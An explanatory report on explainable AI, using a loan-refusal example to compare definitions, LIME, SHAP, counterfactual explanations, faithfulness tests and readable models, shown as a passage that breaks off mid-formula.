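# Explainable AI: what an explanation is, and what it is worth to users, funders and regulators

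## What does it mean for an AI system to explain itself?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that develops ways of telling people why or how an AI system produced a given output. Most such systems are built around a model, which is a mathematical function whose internal numbers, called parameters, a computer has adjusted until the function fits past data. A large language model has billions of parameters, and even a modest credit-scoring model can combine its inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading its parameters. Banks, insurers, hospitals and governments use such models in decisions about people. Customers, courts, supervisors and the firms themselves ask for explanations of the results, and they often want different things from those explanations.

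A woman applies to her bank for a loan. A model uses input features, which are facts about her such as her income, debts and years in her job, to estimate the chance that she will fail to repay. The estimate is above the bank's limit, so the system recommends refusal and the loan officer turns her down. The applicant wants to know why, and what she would have to change to get a different answer. The loan officer, who may know something about her that the model lacks, wants to know whether to follow the recommendation. The developer wants to know whether the model works as designed or reflects some accident in the data. The bank's board is responsible for thousands of these decisions and wants to know whether it can defend them. The supervisor, the public authority that oversees the bank, wants to know whether anyone at the bank understands the model well enough to rely on it.

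In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021), Langer, Oster and colleagues sort the people with an interest in explanations into much the same five roles. The applicant is the decision subject, the person whom the decision concerns. The loan officer is the user, the person who acts on the output, and the bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The literature uses the word "user" inconsistently. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) apply it to an insurer's staff, its director and its clients alike. Langer and colleagues gathered more than 100 publications that recommend explainability to at least one of these groups, and identified 29 benefits that it should bring, including trust, fairness and legal compliance. Most of the publications asserted the benefit without testing it, and none had tested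 whether explainability helps with legal compliance.

The applicant and the loan officer are asking about one output, so they need a local explanation. The developer, the board and the supervisor are mostly asking how the model behaves across all applicants, which calls for a global explanation. Some models supply both without further work. In a decision tree, a chain of if-then questions, anyone can follow the branch that led to the refusal, and can read the whole tree if it is small. For models like neural networks, which have no such branch, firms run a second program that measures how the outputs vary with the inputs and computes a post hoc explanation, one that comes after the output. It may be a list of features showing how much each contributed to the output, as the popular technique SHAP produces. It may also be a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the inputs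 that would have changed the output, for example that the bank would have lent if the applicant's debts had been 15% lower. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, see some irony in using one complex piece of software to address the complexity of another.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model because it comes from a separate calculation. An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the output, and plausible if it convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. In one credit example from Martens and colleagues, an explanation attributes a refusal to "employment stability", a feature the model does not use. The applicant would have no way to tell, because employment stability sounds like something a bank would care about.

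Readers are poor judges of explanations. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) cites 1978 work by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found that people are satisfied with "placebic" information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation. A letter telling an applicant that the bank refused her because she did not meet its lending criteria has that form, but it doesn't tell her which criteria she failed to meet. High satisfaction ratings in a customer survey are therefore weak evidence that the explanations are faithful or even informative.

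Faithfulness is not enough either. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells an applicant she would have got the loan with an income above $3,000, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. This is true of the model, but the bank withholds a shorter explanation that is also true, which is that she would have got the loan if she were a man. A single output usually has many true explanations, and whoever picks among them can mislead without stating anything false. Gilpin and colleagues describe a different problem, in which the explanation is accurate but the model is at fault. A map of the image regions that most influenced a cancer classifier may highlight the hospital's name on the scan.

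Whoever provides an explanation may also have reasons to settle for one that is merely plausible. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that if the goal is to win a person's trust, persuading them that a decision is correct could matter more than telling them its true cause. The explainer and the listener then have different goals, as a bank and a rejected applicant may. Gilpin and colleagues describe systems that people trust undeservedly as a new kind of "dark pattern", a design term for an interface that tricks people into acting against their own aims.

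### Rival definitions

Official bodies disagree on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. The Financial Stability Institute (FSI) is part of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Its paper *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) ties explainability to why a model produced an output, and interpretability to how it did so, which concerns the model's inner workings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reverses these meanings in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing AI risk. There, explainability concerns how a system works, while interpretability concerns why it produced an output, and what that output means given what the system is for. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote.

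The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* calls for plain information, where feasible and useful, on the data, factors and logic behind a decision, so that the people affected can understand the output. A bank with an excellent technical account of its model could still fail this test if its customers could not understand its decisions. Miller treats explainability and interpretability as the same thing.

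The difference matters because a bank that promises "explainability" will lead a reader of NIST's framework to expect an account of how the system works, but a reader of the FSI paper to expect the reasons for an output. The American wording may change, since NIST (2026) has released for comment a draft successor to the framework, newly titled SI (for "super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0.

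The definitions from here on follow the FSI paper. An explanation is information given to a person to answer why or how an AI system produced an output. Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a system's output to a person, and interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings. An interpretable model is also explainable, and a model that nobody can interpret may still be explainable to some extent by post hoc methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues stress that these are matters of degree, and that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent".

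Explainable AI (XAI) lacks an agreed vocabulary, which Preece and colleagues attribute to the different concerns that engineers, theorists, lawyers and critics brought to the subject. Explanation first became a concern with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, had a significant explanation component. Such programs could print a trace of their steps, but Preece and colleagues recall that developers often found the traces hard to interpret and that users could make little of them. Interest returned with neural networks. In the late 2010s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the programme that gave XAI its name. It sought reasons for a network's predictions, such as classifying a picture as a cat because of the ears and whiskers. In Europe, meanwhile, scholars were debating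 whether new data protection rules gave people a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asked how anyone could prove such an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing".

### How people explain things to one another

Miller thought that XAI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, so he surveyed over 250 publications in philosophy and psychology to find a better basis. His main finding is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People tend to ask why an event happened instead of something else. Philosophers call the event the fact and the alternative that didn't happen the foil, which people often leave unstated.

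The question "Why did you refuse me?" can have several foils. A loan applicant may be asking why the bank refused her when she expected approval, why it refused her when it lent to her brother on the same salary, or why it refused her now when it lent to her two years ago. The true answers might be, respectively, her debts, her brother's longer time in his job, and a stricter limit that the bank adopted last spring. A ranked list of features partly answers the first question but hardly helps with the other two. A foil can also simplify the explanation, which then only has to cover the difference between the two cases. In Miller's example, software that sorts pictures of small creatures can explain why it chose "spider" over "beetle" by pointing to eight legs where a beetle has six, without mentioning eyes or wings.

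People also rarely want the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a possibly endless number, and various biases influence their choice. Explanation is social too, part of a conversation in which the explainer allows for what the listener already believes. Miller adds that statistical generalisations make unsatisfying explanations unless they come with an underlying cause. This is awkward for credit scoring, because "People with your profile default more often" may be the most honest thing a bank can tell an applicant.

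Miller's account has limits. It mostly covers explanations of particular events, which suits the applicant better than a supervisor who wants to know how a model treats everyone. Some of the philosophers he surveys deny that every why-question has a foil, and argue that people sometimes just want to know how something came about. And because people habitually select which causes to mention, the bank in the example above could leave the applicant's sex out of its explanation.

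### Why no single definition has held

Lipton argues that "interpretability" refers to several properties that a model can have separately. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has a meaning that a person can understand. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure, for example when mathematicians can prove that it will reach a unique solution. A post hoc explanation may convey something useful without showing how the model works.

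These distinctions show that, contrary to common belief, simple kinds of model are not always interpretable and neural networks sometimes are. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, is no longer simulatable once it has thousands of inputs, and a compact neural network may be easier to work through than a very deep decision tree. Weights that look meaningful can also be misleading. For example, the weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. Lipton also observes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. A loan officer who decided the case unaided could give reasons for the refusal, but they would be post hoc, and no one could check them against the workings of the officer's brain.

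Gilpin and colleagues make a similar argument about the word "explanation". They class it among what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called suitcase words, which have many meanings and which different people unpack differently. Developers can build something that meets a technical definition of explanation but is no use to the person who asked for one. Gilpin and colleagues propose judging an explanation by its purpose, what its audience already knows, and how much access the system has to its own reasoning. If a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian, the developer needs to know how the car's software read the sensor data, the passenger needs to know that the car was sparing a life, and a court needs to know who is responsible for the damage.

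Martens and colleagues take the now common view that whether an explanation is good depends on its goal, audience and context. The goals they list are winning acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions, catching errors, improving the model and helping people learn over the long run. Context matters because stakes differ. In one of their invented examples, a card company explains to its customers why it did not flag their transactions as fraud. Nobody wants these explanations, and at one cent for each of 100 million transactions a day, they cost the company a million dollars daily.

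Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, the working picture of the matter that the person already has. By that definition alone, an explanation would count as better for agreeing with its reader, and they warn of a doctor who follows bad advice because the explanation does not clash with the doctor's existing beliefs. An explanation therefore has to be faithful as well as fit the mental model, and unfaithfulness comes first on their list of seven ways in which explanations go wrong. Nobody knows how often any of the seven occurs in practice. Their examples are illustrations, and they call for studies to count real cases.

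### Justification, documentation and evidence of performance

Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Models often use proxies, which are features that correlate with default but don't cause it. A faithful explanation of the refusal describes the model, and the applicant may learn little about her finances from it.

An explanation may not show that the refusal was right, either. A justification gives reasons why a decision is a good one, and Miller points out that it need not describe how anyone reached the decision. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, argue that XAI methods describe decisions but do not justify them. A method can show that the applicant's debts weighed heavily in the estimate. The debts had that weight because it made the model's predictions more accurate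 during training. If she asks why accuracy on that data should govern whether she gets a loan, the people who chose the data and the target have to answer.

"Explanation" sometimes has a third meaning, which is documentation of what a system is for, what data went into it and what its known limits are. NIST has been drafting templates that would let developers describe datasets and models in a comparable way, according to MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026). Such a document is useful to a board or a supervisor, but it is the same for every applicant, so it cannot explain why a bank refused a particular one.

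Evidence that a system works differs from an explanation of its decisions. NIST lists being "valid and reliable" separately from being explainable, and treats it as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. Tests on realistic data provide this evidence, including rates of false alarms and missed cases, and a bank can run them without explaining any decisions. Lipton concludes that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose.

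He replies that people ask for explanations when the test does not capture everything they care about. One model he discusses predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the hospital data, because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them had died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have received less of the treatment that had been keeping them alive. A better score on the same records would not have exposed the problem.

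## How are explanations of a single decision produced, and how do they fail?

If a bank scores applicants with a model that people can read, the calculation itself explains any single refusal. Otherwise, the bank needs a post hoc explanation.

### Models that people can read

Lenders have long used scorecards, which divide each feature into bands and assign points to each band, perhaps 20 points for a monthly income under $2,000 and 35 for anything higher. The lender adds up the applicant's points and approves the loan if the total reaches a cut-off. To explain a refusal, the loan officer looks for the features on which the applicant earned few points. A small decision tree is just as easy to read.

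A generalised additive model (GAM) works like a scorecard with curves in place of bands. Its prediction y comes from the formula

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

where x₁ to xₘ are the features, each f is a curve that training fits to the data, and β₀ is a constant. The function g puts the prediction on a scale on which the contributions add up, which for a probability is usually the logarithm of the odds. Anyone can plot the curve for income and read off how much a given income adds.

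Koike (2026), in *BAM*, works through a prediction of this kind for a passenger on the Titanic. The constant (−0.010) and the model's three terms (0.005, −2.012 and 0.097) sum to about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. Nothing else enters the calculation, so the explanation must be faithful. The second term clearly decided the prediction.

In the formula above, an income of $3,000 adds the same amount however much the applicant owes. Real features often interact, so many GAMs add terms that depend on a pair of features. Koike measured the effect on the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used GAM that builds its curves out of many small decision trees. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, adding these terms cut the EBM's typical error from 99.8 to 49.4, but readers must then study surfaces as well as curves.

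### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to a model's inner workings. It makes many copies of the applicant's data with slightly altered values and obtains the model's score for each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to her actual data. The largest coefficients in that linear model become the explanation. They might show that, for applicants similar to her, each extra $1,000 of debt lowers the score by about a point.

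Someone has to decide how close LIME's copies should be to the original case. Suppose the score drops sharply once debt passes a certain limit. If the copies all fall on one side of the limit, debt will appear to have no effect. If they fall on both sides, LIME will show the score falling gradually as debt rises, which doesn't happen anywhere in the model.

### SHAP, with a worked example

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows its arithmetic from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff fairly among players who had earned it together. In SHAP the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the score of some reference. The contribution of feature i is

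φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. There are n features, and |S| is the number in the set. v(S) is the score when the features in S take the applicant's values and all the others take the reference's values. The last bracket is the change in score from switching feature i to the applicant's value. The fraction weights these changes so that φᵢ is their average over every possible order of switching the features.

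Suppose that a model uses only income and debt, that a higher score means lower risk, and that the bank lends at 50 or above. The applicant scores 45. The reference is Alan, an existing customer who scores 50. If Alan had the applicant's income, he would score 60. If he had her debt instead, he would score 40. With both, he would score 45, because his inputs would be identical to hers.

Her income adds 10 points if switched first (from 50 to 60) and 5 if switched after debt (from 40 to 45), so its average contribution is +7.5. Her debt subtracts 10 points if switched first and 15 if switched second, so its average contribution is −12.5. The two contributions sum to −5, the difference between her score and Alan's. The bank can tell her that her application failed because of her debt and that her income helped.

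Another customer, Beth, scores 40. She would score 42 with the applicant's income and 48 with the applicant's debt. If we compare the applicant with Beth, the same arithmetic gives a contribution of (2 − 3) / 2 = −0.5 for income and (8 + 3) / 2 = +5.5 for debt.

| Reference | Neither of her features | Her income only | Her debt only | Both | Income contributes | Debt contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
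| Alan | 50 | 60 | 40 | 45 | +7.5 | −12.5 |
| Beth | 40 | 42 | 48 | 45 | −0.5 | +5.5 |

The two explanations give opposite reasons for the same applicant, model and score. Both are correct, because one explains why she scored 45 when Alan scored 50, and the other why she scored 45 when Beth scored 40. The reference customer serves as what Miller calls the foil. In practice, programs usually average over a background sample of many customers. If the sample were just Alan and Beth, the program would give a third explanation, in which income contributes +3.5 and debt −3.5. A lender legally required to state its main reasons for a refusal could therefore cite debt or income, depending on whom it chose for the comparison.

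*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of SHAP's many variants, notes that some definitions of the Shapley value are sensitive to arbitrary baselines, while others build in a meaningful comparison. Readable models only partly avoid this problem. The points on a scorecard are fixed, but the loan officer still has to compare the applicant with someone to say that she earned "few" points for her debt.

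The calculation requires a score for every possible set of features, which means four scores for two features and more than a million for twenty. Programs such as KernelSHAP therefore estimate the contributions from a sample of those sets. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to avoid most of this computation. Convenience may partly explain SHAP's popularity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by British regulators in which financial firms used SHAP and other measures of feature importance more than any other explanation methods.

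### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have raised her score enough for the loan to be approved. The table already shows that a large change would have worked, since she would have scored 60 with her own income and Alan's debt. Suppose she owes $20,000 and the program finds that her score would reach 50 if she owed $16,000. The bank can then tell her that it would have lent to her if she had owed $4,000 less.

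A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a person's data that would have changed the decision. It is short, true of the model and easy to understand. Martens and colleagues compare a list of the top 100 features with being told that an extra $200 of income would have been enough, and the second is clearly more useful to a rejected applicant. But the search depends on how "smallest" is defined. The program needs a rule for weighing a dollar of income against a dollar of debt, and another for whether two modest changes count as smaller than one big one. Different rules produce different counterfactuals for the same person.

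The advice may also be useless. A loan applicant probably does not have $4,000 to spare. If she raises it by selling the van she drives for work, her income falls, but the counterfactual assumed it would stay the same. If she pays the debt down over a year, the bank may by then have a new model or a higher cut-off. She could also borrow the money from her brother without the bank knowing. She would then meet the model's criteria without being any more likely to repay, which gives banks a reason to be wary of such precise advice. Martens and colleagues point out that a counterfactual reveals the bank's cut-offs, and that fraudsters could use explanations of flagged payments to learn what to avoid, such as round amounts.

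### Unfaithful explanations, and how researchers test for them

Most tests of faithfulness change the inputs and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of feature attribution methods, describes several versions. A comprehensiveness test removes the top-ranked features and measures how far the prediction drops. A sufficiency test keeps only those features and again measures the drop. A third checks whether the features' contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference.

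The survey stresses that these tests are not equivalent, and the credit example shows this. SHAP's contributions add up by design, so the explanations based on Alan and Beth both pass the sum test, which therefore can't distinguish between them. The removal test, with Beth as the reference, replaces the applicant's values with Beth's one at a time. Replacing debt lowers the applicant's score from 45 to 42, and replacing income raises it from 45 to 48. Each change moves the score by 3 points, although SHAP gave debt eleven times the weight of income.

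Another problem with removal tests is that they must replace the removed feature with some other value. The replacement can create people who do not exist, such as a pensioner with two years of adult life, and the model's training data contained no such people. One remedy is to retrain the model without the feature. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people who rely on post hoc explanations often have no access to the model. Retraining also produces a different model from the one that made the decision.

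A cleaner test is to explain a model whose workings are known. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM on a US health survey with 442,067 respondents to identify people who had had a heart attack. Because an EBM is readable, they could calculate each feature's importance exactly. They then ran KernelSHAP and LIME on the EBM as though it were opaque, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

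KernelSHAP's ranking scored 0.72 with 25 explanation samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME's stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, meaning it ordered roughly four in five pairs of features correctly. LIME's overlap score for the ten most important features was 0.45, or about six of the ten. These figures concern importance across the whole population, so they don't show how often either method misleads a single person. Errors in individual explanations could partly cancel out in the average.

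*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) comes closer to single decisions. It applies metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for cases where nobody knows the right answer, to sets of models that predict about equally well. The tester changes the input in a controlled way and checks whether the output changes as it should. On Californian house prices, SHAP and LIME each failed the faithfulness check 6% of the time. On wine quality, which the models predicted from 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP failed it 26% of the time and LIME 20%. Both methods did far better than random attributions. However, credit data may well resemble the wine data more than the housing data, because income, debts and years in a job tend to move together.

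### Unstable explanations

Two runs of the same program on the same applicant can produce different explanations, because the program samples the orders of features at random. In the comparison with Alan, a program that tried only one of the two possible orders would report +10 for income and −15 for debt if income came first, and +5 and −10 if debt did. With twenty features there are about 2.4 billion billion orders, and the program tries a tiny fraction of them. Sampling more orders reduces the error. Fixing the random seed, a common shortcut, only makes the program repeat the same error.

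Small changes to the applicant's data can also change the explanation drastically. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite 2018 research showing that methods which alter the inputs, such as LIME, are more prone to this than methods which use the model's gradients, a measure of how steeply its output changes as each input changes. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* found far more failures when it checked whether attributions respond proportionately than when it checked their faithfulness. The violation rate for proportionality was 51% for SHAP and 33% for LIME on house prices, and about 70% for both on wine.

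It is unclear how much of this instability is the fault of the explanation methods. If the model itself treats two nearly identical applicants very differently, a faithful explanation should differ too. Whether the model or the method is at fault will matter little to the applicants comparing their letters, but an unstable explanation is a reason to check the model before discarding the method.

### Disagreement between methods

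Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms who used post hoc methods in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal where, according to one explanation, a past bankruptcy made refusal more likely and, according to another, it made refusal less likely.

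The interviewees cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. They cared little about the raw numbers, which 24 of them considered not directly comparable between methods. Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' criteria into six measures of agreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Two lists of five that share three features score 0.6. Tests with six explanation methods, eight models and four datasets confirmed that disagreement was frequent across different types of model and data.

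They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participant either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The samples are small, but the participants knew the tools, and a loan officer is unlikely to do better.

LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong. LIME describes how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's features, and SHAP describes how she differs from a reference, so a feature can matter a lot on one measure and hardly at all on the other. Even within SHAP, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the choice of definition affects how many features appear to matter and how well the explanation does on faithfulness tests.

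Engineers can reduce the disagreement between explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to train models that lets engineers adjust how much the explanations disagree. However, two explanations can agree and still both be unfaithful to the model.

### Deliberate manipulation

A bank that gets several true explanations can discard the ones that mention sex, as the previous section described. It can also rig the model so that the explanation tools give false results. The computer scientist Dylan Slack and others, cited by Krishna and colleagues, demonstrated this weakness in LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on altered copies of an applicant's data, which often don't resemble any real person's. A dishonest lender can build a system that discriminates when the data look real and otherwise applies a harmless rule, such as one based on debt. LIME and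 SHAP mostly collect outputs from the harmless rule, so they wrongly identify debt as the reason for the refusal.

The weakness is in how the explanation method queries the model, so an auditor who sees only the explanations is unlikely to notice it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research concluding that post hoc methods are ineffective when the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposed interests, because the provider has too much freedom in choosing the explanation. An auditor with access to the model can ignore the explanations and compare how the model treats real men and women.

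Bin Tareaf and colleagues show why that comparison matters even when nobody cheats. At a fixed threshold, their EBM detected 89% of men's past heart attacks but only 75% of women's. They then deleted every term that involved sex, so a faithful explanation of the edited model would give sex no weight. Yet averaged over five runs, the gap between men and women only fell from 12.8 percentage points to 4.3, because other features still carried information about sex. They reduced it to about one point by also giving men and women different starting scores, which meant using sex openly. Similarly, a lender could drop sex from its model, truthfully report that sex played no part in any refusal, and still treat women worse.

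### The lack of a ground truth

All these failures are harder to deal with because there is usually no correct explanation to compare against. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the lack of any accepted measure of correctness or completeness among the basic limitations of post hoc methods. The known-model test avoids this problem by using a model that is already readable, but a method that does well on a readable EBM could do worse on a large neural network. Researchers also can't check an estimate against a single "true" Shapley value, because there are several definitions, each with its own true value.

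Methods can therefore pass one reasonable test and fail another. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP's attributions correlated weakly with the size of each feature's measured effect (0.26 to 0.28) and did not reliably match its direction. A language model's stated reasons don't provide ground truth either, because they are another output that needs explaining.

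### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

Because of such problems, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models wherever possible, not on black boxes with explanations attached. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be a readable model that could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong about some people, and the bank can't tell which.

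Rudin and colleagues reject the common objection that readable models predict less well. They argue that most algorithms reach similar accuracy on tabular data, the rows and columns that banks mostly work with, and that researchers have built interpretable neural networks for images without losing accuracy. They add that benchmarks understate the case for readable models because the data in a benchmark is fixed, while in a real project people who can see what a model is doing can find and fix errors in the data.

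Several comparisons support them. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) used 68,500 runs on 20 tabular datasets to compare seven GAMs with seven common machine learning models, and found no strict trade-off. In the heart attack study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who hasn't. The EBM scored 0.843, and the best of the nine other models scored 0.844.

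The same study supports the argument about data errors. Earlier models built on this survey had scored about 0.89. Two of their features, a chest scan and a diagnosis of heart disease, were largely consequences of heart trouble, so the models were partly relying on information that already contained the answer. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, fifty times the difference between the EBM and the best rival.

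Readable models do worse in larger and more recent comparisons. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a continuously updated benchmark for tabular data, and *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a new model, reproduces its standings as of October 2026. The benchmark covers 51 datasets and ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a higher rating means more wins in head-to-head comparisons. It also measures how far each method falls short of the best one on each dataset. The table shows four of the 99 methods. XGBoost combines so many decision trees that nobody can read the result. Kumo-Tabular, the leader, is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from any table of past cases it receives.

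| Method | Readable? | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method | Gap when predicting categories | Gap when predicting quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (tuned) | Yes | 949 | 34.6% | 33.1% | 38.8% |
| EBM (tuned) | Yes | 1,220 | 21.2% | 22.7% | 16.9% |
| XGBoost (tuned) | No | 1,336 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 11.3% |
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |

Rudin's claim holds up fairly well when the EBM is compared with XGBoost. The difference in their ratings implies that XGBoost would do better on about two datasets in three, but mostly by small margins. When the task is to predict a category, such as whether a borrower will default, the EBM's average gap is only about two points larger than XGBoost's.

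It does not hold against the new foundation models on this benchmark. Kumo-Tabular's lead over the EBM implies that it wins by a wide margin on nearly every dataset. When *TabArena* appeared in June 2025, its leading method was 160 points ahead of tuned XGBoost. By October 2026 the lead had grown to 621 points, although the field of competitors had also changed. The foundation models are also harder to explain than XGBoost, because each prediction depends on the past cases supplied with the query as well as on the network's parameters.

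It is unclear how much of this lead a bank would see. In the heart attack study, two older foundation models did no better than the EBM, and one of them took 1,154 seconds to score 88,413 people, which the EBM did in a tenth of a second. Survey answers contain only so much information about heart attacks, and a more sophisticated model cannot improve on one that already uses all of it. Loan default may be similar, since many defaults result from later events, such as illness or divorce, that no application form records. *TabAbax* acknowledges that its training method may make the model weaker on tasks with a weak signal and a lot of noise, and says that many real datasets are like this.

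Koike objects that supposedly readable models are often unreadable. The curves and surfaces that an EBM learns can be so irregular that an expert cannot check them against existing knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative uses only 15 terms, each with a simple hill or valley shape. On the bicycle data its error was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for an EBM without pairs and 49.4 for an EBM with them. So even among models designed to be readable, there can be a trade-off between accuracy and how easily people can read them.

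There is also no single best readable model for a bank to adopt. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a compact formula, consistently performed best at predicting quantities. For predicting categories, the researchers found no stable ranking and could not tell in advance from a dataset's characteristics which method would suit it.

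A bank therefore has to measure how much performance it loses by using a readable model on its own loans. *General Pitfalls* recommends starting with a simple model, moving to generalized additive models (GAMs) and then to more complex models, and comparing performance at each step. If a black box would prevent only a handful more defaults a year than a readable model, the bank loses almost nothing by following Rudin's principle. If it would prevent thousands more, the bank has to weigh those defaults against the number of refused applicants who would get a wrong reason, which it can't reliably count.

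## How does the thing to be explained change as AI takes on wider tasks?

So far the bank has had to explain one number, calculated from a short list of inputs. It could also ask a language model to write an assessment of the whole application, or give the application to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as email and databases. These wider tasks may call for more explanation, depending on why someone needs it.

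### Explanation and incomplete goals

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the need for explanation to what they call incompleteness. Developers have to state formally what counts as a good output, usually as a quantity for the computer to maximise. If this formal goal covers everything people care about, testing the system against it is enough. If it leaves something out, a system can score well and still do harm, and an explanation is one way to show what is missing. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk met its developers' specification, which did not require the prediction to hold for patients who had not yet received extra care.

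Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be measured. A bank that puts an applicant's chance of default at 20% can price that risk. But if the bank wants its lending to be "fair", it may be unable to say exactly what it means by the word, and more data about applicants won't settle the matter. Doshi-Velez and Kim find other kinds of incompleteness. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Designers may build a clinical system to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that nobody fully understands.

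They also name systems that need no explanation, including ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Either their errors have no serious consequences, or engineers have studied the problem and validated the system so thoroughly that people trust it even though it isn't perfect.

These examples suggest that the need for explanation doesn't simply grow with the scope of the task. Collision avoidance is a hard problem with lives at stake, yet it is on the exempt list, while a loan score with four inputs is not. A program that writes long, computer-checkable mathematical proofs has an enormous task, but its goal is completely specified, since each proof either passes the check or fails. Mathematicians may still want to know why the theorem is true, but they don't need an explanation to be sure that it is.

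Wider tasks usually leave more of the goal unstated. "Estimate this applicant's chance of default" omits fairness and perhaps a few other things, while "Deal with this application" omits how long to wait for a missing payslip, whom the system may contact, and what to do if the applicant says in her letter that she is ill. The need for explanation therefore tends to grow with scope, but only because more of the goal goes unstated, and a good test can prevent that.

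The argument shows where testing falls short, but not that an explanation will make up the difference. The bank could also limit what the system may do or have people review its work. In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, the Harvard computer scientist Hima Lakkaraju says explanations are of real use when a tool is good enough to use but wrong often enough that a person must sometimes overrule it. By that standard, an explanation is worth little if nobody has the power or time to overrule the tool.

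### A score from fixed inputs

The woman who applied for a loan has a credit file of about forty pages, containing payslips, a year of bank statements, a tenancy agreement and a letter about two missed card payments. A credit-scoring model uses only a few numbers from it. She may ask which inputs mattered if she wants to contest the refusal, and so may the loan officer who can overrule the model. The question is sensible because there are few inputs and everyone understands what a debt is. Feature attributions and counterfactuals try to answer it, with the faults already described.

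Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, use an invented clinic to show how convenient this situation is. The clinic decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day by calculating

s = 1.0 × (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 × (raised troponin) + 0.5 × (over 65) − 1.0 × (clear non-cardiac cause)

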